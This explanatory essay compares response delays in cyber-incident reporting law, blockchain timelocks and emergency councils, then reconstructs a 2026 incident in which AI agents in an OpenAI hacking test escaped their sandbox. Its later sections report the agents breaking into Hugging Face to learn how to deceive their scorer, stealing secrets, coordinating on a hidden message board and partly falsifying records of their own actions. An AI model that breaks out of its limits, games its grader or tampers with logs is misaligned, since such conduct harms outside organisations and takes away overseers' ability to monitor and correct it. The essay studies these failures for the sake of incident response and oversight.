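A CIRCIA report would pass through several steps before it protected anyone else. The victim has 72 hours to file. CISA must review the report immediately and has 24 hours to share it with other federal agencies. It must also "rapidly" send out anonymized warnings and advice, but the law sets no deadline in hours. Other companies then need time to act on the warning.

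A 72-hour deadline is far too slow for an outbreak like Slammer, which did most of its spreading within ten minutes. A report could still help victims rebuild or warn people about the next version of the malware, though even that might come too late. Under a 72-hour rule, a British hospital that WannaCry hit on the morning of 12 May 2017 would have had until the morning of 15 May to report, and by that day a version with a different domain was already circulating.

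Reports are more useful when an attack spreads for days. In a hypothetical attack, criminals exploit one flaw to break into ten companies a day for 30 days. The first victim reasonably believes after 12 hours that it has been attacked, and reports 72 hours later, at the legal limit. CISA takes a day to issue a warning, and other companies take another day to repair the flaw. The warning takes effect after five and a half days. By then 55 companies have fallen victim, but the warning could protect the remaining 245. If the first victim instead reports within 12 hours of forming its belief, the warning takes effect after three days and could protect another 25.

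Faster reporting saves a much larger share of victims if each victim helps the attack spread to others. If the number of victims starts at one and doubles every day, it reaches eight after three days and about 45 after five and a half.

Both calculations assume that everyone acts on the warning, which is optimistic given how many NHS organisations had not acted on theirs before WannaCry.

An intrusion can also stay hidden for months. If a company discovers one after 200 days and reports it at a three-day legal deadline, the reporting period makes up about 1.5% of the total delay. The report can't undo the theft, but it may help other victims discover that they were attacked too. It can describe indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses an intruder's software contacts or the files it leaves behind. Other companies can search their own records for these traces, and one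 that would have discovered its intrusion on day 300 may find it soon after day 200.

If Services Australia had been under a rule like CIRCIA's when Australia's Medicare portal was breached, the reporting period would probably have started when it learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. It took five days to tell the cyber security centre, so it would have missed the deadline by about two days. But the rule would not have shortened the 84 days before the email, because it would have applied to Services Australia and not to OpenAI. Reporting duties for AI developers could fill that gap.

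### Evidence that reports produce warnings

The best-known example of one victim warning others is the SolarWinds compromise, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software. The security company FireEye discovered it in 2020 while investigating a breach of its own systems, and published what other customers should look for. CISA then ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected products. But FireEye published its findings voluntarily and was unusually skilled at investigating breaches. Most hospitals and water utilities would be able to report much less.

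There is much less evidence that legal deadlines produce warnings, or faster ones. CIRCIA's mandatory reports don't exist yet. When CISA made its case for them in 2024, it estimated the costs in dollars but did not quantify benefits such as earlier detection of large campaigns and faster repair of flaws. CISA official Chris Butera told MeriTalk that the agency can already use reports to "identify emerging cyber campaigns" and warn potential targets. His account is plausible, but it comes from the agency that would receive the reports, and it doesn't show how often a warning follows or how long it takes.

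CISA expected its proposed rule to cost government and industry $2.6 billion over 11 years, or about $245 million a year after discounting. *CIRCIA* (Jaikaran, 2024), a briefing for Congress, puts the cost of cybercrime to the United States at more than $450 billion in 2024. On those figures, the rule would need to prevent only about one dollar in every 1,800 of losses to cover its cost. However, estimates of cybercrime losses are rough, and some of the total probably comes from fraud that these reports would do little to prevent. Jaikaran also suggests that Congress may want to examine whether CISA can turn the reports into useful intelligence.

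Better evidence on whether the deadline works may come once the rule is in force. CISA will then have to brief congressional leaders every month on the number of reports, the trends in them and their known uses. The most useful measure would be the time between a report and the resulting warning, but the law does not require the briefings to include it.

### Sending help, finding patterns and imposing discipline

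CISA and Congress expect mandatory reporting to help victims as well as produce warnings. CISA's proposed form would let an organisation ask for assistance, but victims can already do that without a legal deadline, and a victim that waits 72 hours has probably lost its chance to contain the intruder. Sending all reports to one place would be more useful when many organisations need help at once, as they did during WannaCry.

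Finding patterns is a stronger reason for mandatory reporting, because it depends more on how many organisations report than on how quickly. Suppose a campaign hits five companies, and CISA needs reports from at least two to notice the connection. If each company independently has a 20% chance of reporting, CISA gets enough reports 26% of the time, compared with 91% if each has a 60% chance. A legal duty to report could reveal many campaigns that voluntary reporting misses, even if some companies ignore it.

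Reporting could also discipline companies that neglect security, but CIRCIA deliberately limits this. Regulators generally may not take action against a company using information they have only from its CIRCIA report, but they can use information that CISA obtains by subpoena. This gives companies a good reason to report without waiting for a subpoena and probably makes their reports more candid, but it also lets some poor security go unpunished.

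The SEC relies more on discipline by investors, who can sell their shares, and on its own power to bring cases. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rule* (2026), an online compliance guide, describes settlements in October 2024 with four technology companies over misleading statements about the SolarWinds compromise. Check Point paid $995,000 and Mimecast paid $990,000. The settlements came almost four years after the compromise became public and concerned inaccurate disclosure, so they provide little evidence about whether the four-day deadline works.

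### The risk of early mistakes

An organisation that reports within days may get important facts wrong. CISA accepts this, and its proposal would let organisations answer "unknown at this time" in a first report if they do so in good faith. They would have to supply the missing facts once they learned them and correct significant errors, but they would not have to file again for every small change. They could also tell CISA that an incident had turned out to be less serious than it first appeared.

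If a company reports a cyber incident without some of the required information, SEC rules already require it to add that information within four business days of determining it. Greenberg Traurig found that these later filings often did not make clear when the company had learned the new facts, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether it met the deadline. Many of the filings mainly confirmed that operations had resumed without serious financial harm.

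The EU's staged reports are a sensible compromise. An organisation can first send a brief notice that something serious is happening, without explaining why, and then send fuller reports when investigators know more.

### Duplicate duties and readable reports

The other main objection is that reporting takes people away from the response. CISA counted more than three dozen federal reporting requirements already in effect, and every state has a data breach law. Mondaq's *PERSPECTIVE* describes how an organisation can lose hours during an incident deciding whether the law covers it, whether the event is serious enough to report, and who has the authority to make these decisions. An organisation can establish beforehand whether it is covered and who decides. It can also have a law firm, insurer or response company file the report, although its own staff still have to supply the facts.

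Congress tried to reduce the duplication by exempting an organisation from reporting to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information in a similar time, and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. A company's SEC filing seems unlikely to qualify, because it is written for investors and its deadline runs from when the company decides the incident is material. Separately, federal agencies that receive incident reports must pass them to CISA within 24 hours.

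National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing duties, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The text is not yet public, so companies cannot yet judge the result.

Some companies also warned CISA that it would receive too many reports to use. CISA expected about 210,000 over the 11 years it analysed, or 52 a day on average. The daily number would be higher once reporting became mandatory, because the 11 years began in 2023, before the requirement took effect. CISA replied that it was more worried about receiving too few reports, and that technology could help it handle large volumes.

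This is more realistic if software can read the reports. On 9 November 2026, CISA updated its existing form with questions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack methods. If two victims choose the same entry, a computer can match their reports even if they would have described the attack differently. CISA's proposed rule would go further by requiring copies of any malware the victim found, along with indicators of compromise. Security software elsewhere could then start looking for the same traces within minutes of a warning.

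Such reports could eventually take very little time to prepare, and a company could send the technical data immediately while its staff worked on the rest. But CIRCIA forbids CISA to require an incident report sooner than 72 hours after the victim reasonably believes the incident has occurred, so only Congress can shorten the deadline.

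## Built-in delays in blockchain programs

A timelock is a fixed wait between a decision and its effect. Unlike a reporting deadline, which sets the longest time a company may take to act, it sets a minimum, giving people time to object, move their money or step in. Developers often build timelocks into programs that run on blockchains, and some proposals would impose similar waits on AI agents' transactions.

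A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep without a central record-keeper. A smart contract is a program stored on that ledger. It can hold money and pays out whenever the conditions in its code are met, without anyone's approval. Payments are normally final, so the victim of a mistake can't ask an official to cancel the transaction, as a stock trader sometimes can.

Users can often change a smart contract's code by voting with tokens, digital units they can buy and sell. *An Architecture for Decentralised Deployment and Operation of Blockchain Applications* (2026) describes three settings for such votes: a minimum time before anyone counts them, a limit on how long voting lasts, and a timelock, or delay, before the new code takes effect. Users who dislike an approved change can prepare for it during the timelock, for example by withdrawing their money.

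### The DAO's 27-day lock

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is ether. bad.technology's *The DAO Hack* reports that the fund raised 12.7 million ether, which was 14% of all ether in existence and worth about $150 million at the time. On 17 June 2016, a thief exploited a flaw in the code and drained about 3.6 million ether.

The thief could not yet spend the stolen ether, which had gone into an offshoot of the fund. In *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, Ethereum's co-founder Buterin (2016) told users that the program's rules barred withdrawals from there for about 27 days. According to SiliconANGLE (2016), the rule was a precaution against rapid withdrawals. An earlier delay in the same program had not prevented the theft. WithSecure Labs (2016) pointed out that the thief's request to create the offshoot had to wait at least seven days,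 so the thief must have made it by about 10 June, but nobody had stopped it.

Buterin proposed a soft fork, a tightening of Ethereum's rules that would freeze the stolen ether without reversing any transaction. This would leave time to discuss whether to return the money. Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum soft fork DoS vector* (2016) reported that by 28 June friendly hackers had used the same flaw to move the rest of the fund out of the thief's reach, and that the community strongly supported a freeze from 30 June. But on 28 June, Lange's *Security Alert* (2016) warned that an attacker could exploit a flaw in the freeze to slow the network.

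The community turned to a hard fork, a change that computers running the old software would reject. The Ethereum Foundation's *To fork or not to fork* (2016) announced on 15 July that an online vote would decide whether Geth, a widely used program for running Ethereum, would adopt the fork by default. According to the DAO Wiki, the hard fork took effect on 20 July and moved nearly 12 million ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim their money.

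That was 33 days after the theft and about six days after the 27-day lock expired. It was still in time because the thief had to go through a withdrawal process after the lock expired. A one-week lock would probably have been too short, since even the faulty freeze would have taken 13 days to begin.

Opponents of the hard fork held that "code is law". They argued that investors had agreed to let the program decide who got the money, and the program had allowed the thief's transactions. If a majority could undo one payment because it disliked the result, every later payment would depend on the majority's approval. Supporters thought investors had agreed to take investment risks but not to let someone exploit a programming error. *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016) described a community that disagreed about the remedy and even about whether there was a problem to fix.

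The objection about precedent is serious, but the lock made this theft unusually easy to reverse. If the thief had already spent the ether, a reversal would have taken it from people who had accepted it in good faith. Those who rejected the hard fork kept using the original ledger, where the theft was never reversed, and its currency became known as Ethereum Classic. Both blockchains still operate.

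Buterin also advised developers not to put more than about $10 million in a single contract until they had more experience, unless the community could easily reverse a failure. This cap limits the damage no matter how slowly people respond.

### A wait before the vote at Beanstalk

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. Its users could vote on changes to the program, and an emergency rule let a two-thirds majority put a proposal into effect once it had been public for a day. On 17 April 2022 an attacker used this rule to take control. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), by the developers, Beanstalk Farms, puts the theft at about $77 million of users' assets, not counting Beanstalk's own currency. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* gives a total loss of about $182 million.

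The attacker bought the votes with a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within a single transaction. If the repayment fails, the whole transaction is void, so the lender takes little risk and can lend very large sums without collateral. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* puts this loan at more than a billion dollars. The loan gave the attacker 79% of the votes, according to *Explained*, the security firm Halborn's series on such thefts.

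The one-day wait did not help because it came before the vote. While the proposal was waiting, there was no loan or unusual block of votes to notice. The attacker then borrowed, voted, took the money and repaid the loan in one transaction. If the wait had come after the vote, everyone could have seen that a proposal to empty the program had been approved before it took effect.

Another remedy is to count only votes held at an earlier checkpoint, so that briefly borrowed votes have no effect. Curve Finance, a trading program, weights votes by time. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) reports that this has been effective against flash loans.

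Someone could still have spotted the proposal during that day. The developers could have suspended voting and paused the program, since they did both straight after the theft. They said the flaw was previously unknown. Beanstalk's auditor, Omniscia, said the code it had examined differed from the code in use, but Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the developers disputed this.

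### Compound's delayed repair

Compound is a lending program that rewards its users with COMP, a token that also carries votes. On 29 September 2021, an update took effect that paid some users far too much COMP. Nobody could stop the payments immediately because any change had to go through a seven-day process, according to Robert Leshner, whose company had built the program (The Block, *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*). Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021) explains that the process kept anyone from rushing malicious code through and reduced the company's control.

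Leshner first estimated that no more than 280,000 COMP, or about $80 million, was at risk, of which users had already claimed about 168,000. By 3 October they had claimed 354,000, and he had raised his estimate to 490,000, or about $150 million, according to CoinMarketCap's *Compound's $150M bug fixed but two day wait remains*.

Within hours of the discovery, a user had proposed suspending the payments, so almost all of the long response time was spent waiting for a repair to take effect. Compound (2021) reports that voters supported this proposal, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' programs. Voters passed a second repair the next day, but it could not take effect until its timelock expired. Compound says it took effect on 8 October, while Blockworks says 9 October.

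Users eventually returned 163,000 COMP and left another 130,000 unclaimed. About 200,000, worth some $60 million, remained outstanding. If someone had been able to stop the payments after the first 168,000 COMP, users could not have claimed the roughly 195,000 that followed.

Leshner thought the community needed better ways of introducing changes. Better testing would have prevented the loss. The delay had given voters time to examine the update, yet they approved it by 729,781 votes to none. But testing will not catch every fault, and Compound had no quick way to limit the damage from those it missed.

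In these cases, what people could do during the wait mattered more than its length. Ethereum's users were watching the stolen ether and could jointly change the ledger. Beanstalk's developers could have paused the program but didn't recognise the threat. At Compound, people knew about the fault almost at once, but the delay that protected them from bad updates also delayed the repair.

### Letting a small group skip the wait

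One solution is to keep the delay for changes to the code but let someone pause payments immediately. Many blockchain programs now give this power to an emergency council, a small group that can act without a general vote. Others give it to a few people who hold special digital keys.

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and verified the details of 52 interventions:

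| Who intervened | Cases | Typical time to contain the incident | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| General vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The high success rate for votes is misleading as a measure of containment. Elem and Talmon note that these few cases mostly involved recovering money after something else had stopped the loss. For example, they count the DAO hard fork as a complete success, but it worked because the program had already locked up the stolen ether. The times also start at the first credible alert, so they leave out the period before anyone noticed. The 2022 theft from the Ronin network went unnoticed for six days.

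Elem and Talmon compare the options with a formula:

expected cost = standing cost + Σ p × (time × rate of loss + disruption)

The sum is over the kinds of incident, and p is the probability of each. The standing cost is the users' trust that a program loses because somebody holds emergency powers, even if they never use them.

Suppose a program holds $100 million and has a 10% chance each year of a theft that drains $200,000 a minute. Any pause causes $1 million of disruption. If key holders need 30 minutes, a council 75 minutes and a vote seven days, the annual costs before standing costs are:

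| Who can stop the theft | Loss in a theft | Expected annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Key holders | $6 million | $0.7 million |
| Council | $15 million | $1.6 million |
| General vote | $100 million, the whole fund | $10.1 million |

A council saves $8.5 million a year compared with a vote, and key holders save only $0.9 million more than a council. If users distrust the key holders even slightly more than a council, the council is probably the better choice. But Elem and Talmon admit that nobody can measure the standing cost reliably.

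No council can interrupt a theft that begins and ends in one transaction, as the Beanstalk theft did. Some networks instead check each transaction before it executes, much as a broker's pre-trade controls check an order. Linea, a network built on Ethereum, adopted such a system in January 2026. It simulates every transaction and rejects any that would break a rule set by the program's developers. Elem and Talmon say its design rules out false alarms, but that is true only if the developers have written the right rule.

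### A fast freeze and a slow release

Arbitrum, another network built on Ethereum, combines a council with slower votes. Any nine of the 12 members of its Security Council can together change the network's core code at once. In April 2026 the council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, that had been stolen from Kelp DAO, a separate program, and releasing the ether required a vote. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) dates the freeze to the night of 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) was published almost 23 hours before that, so the freeze probably happened on the 20th. The thief had taken $292 million over the preceding weekend, and the council could reach only about a quarter of it.

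The council froze more stolen funds on 29 October 2026, the day of a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The vote on returning them was due to end on 4 December, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). A further delay of at least 18 days would follow, so the money would stay frozen for at least 54 days. This delay is tolerable because Binance promised to cover its customers' losses and the thief can't use the money in the meantime. Binance also won a worldwide freezing order from courts in Abu Dhabi, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. CoinLab reports that courts there granted an injunction on 18 November, 20 days after the theft.

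A delay can also give the council time to respond. In May 2026 it learned that anyone could send a message that would stop future approved changes from taking effect. The message would have had to wait in a seven-day queue, where the council could cancel it. Members took just over 66 hours to review and install a repair, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) notice of 24 May. They can work faster when they have to; an emergency upgrade described in the foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) took about two hours from the first notice.

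### Who watches the council

Emergency powers are also a target for thieves. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (Garcia, 2026) reports that thieves took about $280 million from Drift, a trading platform, on 1 April 2026 after gaining control of its Security Council's powers. A later article in Halborn's *Explained* series adds that the council had removed its timelocks a few days before the theft and required only two of its five members to approve an action. The thieves made 31 withdrawals in 12 minutes. A timelock would have given the council a chance to notice and cancel the fraudulent instructions.

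A timelock is also useless if someone can remove it without waiting. UPCX, another blockchain program, had a seven-day delay on withdrawals. In April 2025 an attacker gained the power to change its code, removed the delay and took $70 million, according to *Balancing Security and Liquidity*. The delay has to apply to changes to the timelock as well as to the transactions it covers.

Arbitrum's users mostly welcomed the April freeze, but several asked for published rules on when the council may act and who may ask it to. One pointed out that the council had briefly given itself the ability to act as any user, and that nothing limited this power to recovering stolen funds. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026), a plan for the Cardano blockchain, also leaves open how to limit an emergency committee's powers and how ordinary votes should review or reverse its actions.

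Expiry dates can limit emergency powers, but they can also leave a program defenceless. Balancer, a trading program, let its developers pause each pool of money only for a fixed period. When a thief attacked in November 2025, the developers could pause newer pools and contain the loss there, but their power over some older pools had expired and the theft succeeded. Elem and Talmon recommend that such powers expire only after the code has passed specific security tests, and that councils be required to renew their mandates regularly. StakeWise, a program that lost money in the same attack, had an emergency group that recovered $20.7 million. Its team then began a vote to give up the power used for the recovery.

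## The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents were taking a hacking test at OpenAI. Without being told to, they escaped from their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to cheat on the test.

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is the main source for what the company knew and when. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company did not intend to release, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has since released. OpenAI had left some safeguards off so that the test would measure the models' full abilities.

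### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's staff saw the first signs in late May, when one team noticed an agent accessing the internet against the rules and exchanging messages with other agents through an internal server that supplied them with software. OpenAI later found that on 26 May some agents had also used strangers' leaked login details to create files on Hugging Face, though it has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach.

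On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the software server to leave messages and reach other machines. The staff on call still advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI's account gives no reason for that advice.

A week later the agents' heavy use made the server unavailable. Staff who investigated on 5 July found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The staff took it offline, fixed the weakness and brought up a rebuilt server within hours, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

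| Date and time (UTC) | Event | Time from the first breach |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access and messages between agents | 46 days before |
| 27 June | An alert sounds, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 14 days before |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised server offline | 6 days before |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 4 days before |
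| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | 3 days before |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain confidential data from Hugging Face | |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Hugging Face records the agents' last action | 2 days after |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 days after |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI receives an alert about its own systems | 8 days after |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests | 8 days after |
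| 20 July | OpenAI finds the link, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test completely | 9 days after |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 10 days after |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model | 14 days after |

### How Hugging Face stopped the intrusion

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the actions the agents took between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to its own summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is an average of one every 22 seconds. The pace was faster on 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze.

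The number of actions is a poor guide to the damage. Hugging Face said most of them failed (Fortune, 2026), and the early ones took place on other companies' systems. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be related to hacking tests. But they also copied some of Hugging Face's private code and obtained passwords and keys for its internal systems.

Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack. According to noze, nobody connected these warnings in time, partly because the system rated their severity too low. An AI-assisted monitor eventually connected them, and the security team cut off network access on 13 July. The last recorded action came about 58 hours after the first breach. The weekend may have slowed the response, since 11 July was a Saturday. Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026)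 that a serious alert would now reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week".

Hugging Face also needed AI to work out what had happened. It first tried commercial models, but their safety rules blocked requests that contained real attack code. It then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It would have saved more time by choosing and testing such a model before the attack, as it now advises others to do.

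The slowdown may have happened partly because the agents' test runs ended. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, later found that many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, when their runs ended, but it could not establish why so many runs ended then.

### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

When OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for almost six days. The alert was about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own research network, where agents were still taking the same hacking test. Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later.

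The agents kept working during those hours. At 14:43, they used stolen credentials to read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's stores. They gained full control of a machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. At 17:34, three minutes before the responders stepped in, agents completed one of the test's challenges by the intended method.

The alert sounded shortly after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, so the company's response was not unusually slow by human standards. Knight Capital's staff had needed 45 minutes even on a working day. But an automatic halt at 12:03 would have prevented each of the steps above. If the alert had been false, halting would have done little harm, because no customers depend on a research test. A mistaken halt at a stock exchange or a bank does far more harm.

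### Which delay mattered most

The agents worked quickly, but OpenAI's staff had time to stop them before they breached Hugging Face. Staff had seen enough to order a stop by 5 July at the latest, and a stop at any time before 04:38 on 11 July, more than five days later, would have prevented the breach.

| Delay | Length | What a prompt response could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Decision, from the 27 June alert to the first stop on 19 July | 22 days | The whole breach of Hugging Face |
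| Detection, from the first breach to OpenAI's next alert | 8 days 7 hours | Most of the breach |
| Decision and action after that alert | 5 hours 34 minutes | Part of the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems |
| Attribution, from Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's discovery of the link | 4 days | The intrusion into OpenAI's systems on 19 July |

Resuming the tests on 7 July was probably the most damaging decision. Staff knew on 27 June that agents were misusing a server, and by 5 July they knew that agents had taken it over. The tests were already off by then, so OpenAI could have prevented the breach by keeping them off until the agents had a more secure environment. Instead, it repaired the weakness it had found, and within about a day the agents had found another way out. A brief pause on 27 June might not have helped either, because a pause is useful only if people spend it fixing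 the underlying problem, and OpenAI had no stated condition for restarting.

OpenAI's partial explanation is that the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the agents' message board at the time or understand its importance. But the responders had known about it since 27 June, and another team had seen such messages in May. The warning never reached the people who could have kept the tests off. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

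One could reasonably blame detection instead. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasises that OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test. If an alert had sounded at the first breach and OpenAI had again taken 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests, it would have begun at about 10:12 on 11 July, almost six hours before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. That would have limited the damage considerably. But the alert would still have been at least the fourth warning, and staff had not kept the tests off after the first three.

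Slow attribution harmed Hugging Face less, because its staff had already removed the agents. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know which AI model was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies discovered the connection on 20 July, after OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the login details and learned that it already had (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). If the companies had compared evidence on 17 July, OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days before the agents got further into OpenAI's own network.

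Delay also did a kind of harm that did not arise at Knight Capital. Knight's faulty trading program did not learn as it ran, but an AI model in training can learn to repeat misbehaviour that goes uncorrected. The research model was still in training during the weeks when agents had the message board and unauthorised internet access. OpenAI found that the training had sometimes rewarded models for using unofficial channels and probing the systems around them, and that such probing became more common over one of the model's training runs. Acting in May might therefore have produced a model less inclined to break out in July.

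Some of the cheating could have been prevented without monitoring. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those were probably impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them beforehand would have taken away much of the agents' reason to cheat, though OpenAI would have had to be sure that they were impossible and not just very hard.

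### What METR and Redwood Research added

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, 44 days after the intrusion ended. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

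METR also disagreed with Hugging Face's view that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions. It found that within hours of making contact with one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. Their recorded reasoning showed that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to deceive the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check into use, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

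The agents also did extensive research on how to falsify the records of their own actions, which could undermine any after-the-fact review. They succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though all the falsifications it saw were small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the final records that its graders and monitors see. The two groups may have been looking at different records. Either way, an investigator should keep logs where the agents can't reach them.

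The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts, some extremely long, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, though it used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. It also acknowledged that it had tried not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but it stood by its conclusions.

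The larger limitation is the scope OpenAI set. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI did not ask them to examine the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into its systems, its own investigation or its remedies. They had not seen OpenAI's report and did not check its claims. They can therefore explain what the agents did during the attack, but not why staff let the test continue on 27 June or restarted it on 7 July. Almost everything known about those decisions comes from OpenAI.

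According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since called for outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. These experts would be allowed to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

### A rule to pause when in doubt

OpenAI needed several attempts to stop the model itself. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 25 July it ended training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down one more version it had since identified. A kill switch works only if its operator knows where every copy is running, and OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests by model or type.

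OpenAI also adopted a pre-commitment rule. When an alert reaches the safety, security and research teams, they have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The alert that day was genuine, so the new rule would have required a pause.

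OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, so under the rule the notice and the assessment could together take an hour. At the average rate recorded at Hugging Face on 11 July, agents would take about 320 actions in that time. By comparison, the British nuclear regulator expects automatic protection against faults that need a response within roughly the first 30 minutes.

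OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which uses AI to read agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But the people who improved the monitor already knew what to look for, and an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

An incident on 20 September gives some reason for doubt. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which describes California's allegations, an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before people intervened. If the account is right, detection was much faster than in July, but the decision to intervene took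 four times as long as the new rule allows. OpenAI had said in August that it was still working on software to end a test when staff did not respond to an alert.

### The Senate inquiries and California's lawsuit

Official inquiries began in September, about seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role. Solender and Curi's *Scoop* (2026) reported on 10 September that Republican Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. He called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", according to Kapko's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate demands for information from members of both parties.

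California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, 126 days after the intrusion ended. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that this was the first state lawsuit over the attacks and that other attorneys general were investigating. California wants a court to order safer testing and impose financial penalties.

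The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. No court had tested these allegations when the state filed them. OpenAI's own report gives some support to the second allegation by recording what staff saw in May, June and early July, but this doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law.

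The complaint also shows how little an outside authority may know months after an incident. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, it had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents by the time of the lawsuit. The incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and without details nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many were serious. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

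OpenAI disputes this account. In The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri pointed to the company's technical report, the outside investigation and its notices to affected organisations. He said the lawsuit singled OpenAI out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified.

### The Medicare breach and other disclosures

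An agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, after OpenAI's staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission and before the alert of 27 June. It was working on a different task from the hacking test, so stopping that test earlier would not necessarily have kept it out of the portal.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First access | 11 July | 18 June |
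| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Delay | 9 days | 84 days |
| What the victim had done by then | Detected the intrusion, cut it off and disclosed it | Nothing, because it did not know |

Hugging Face needed OpenAI's call mainly to learn who was responsible, while Services Australia needed OpenAI to tell it that an intrusion had happened. Slow notice therefore does the most harm to organisations with weak monitoring, because they are the least able to discover an intrusion themselves.

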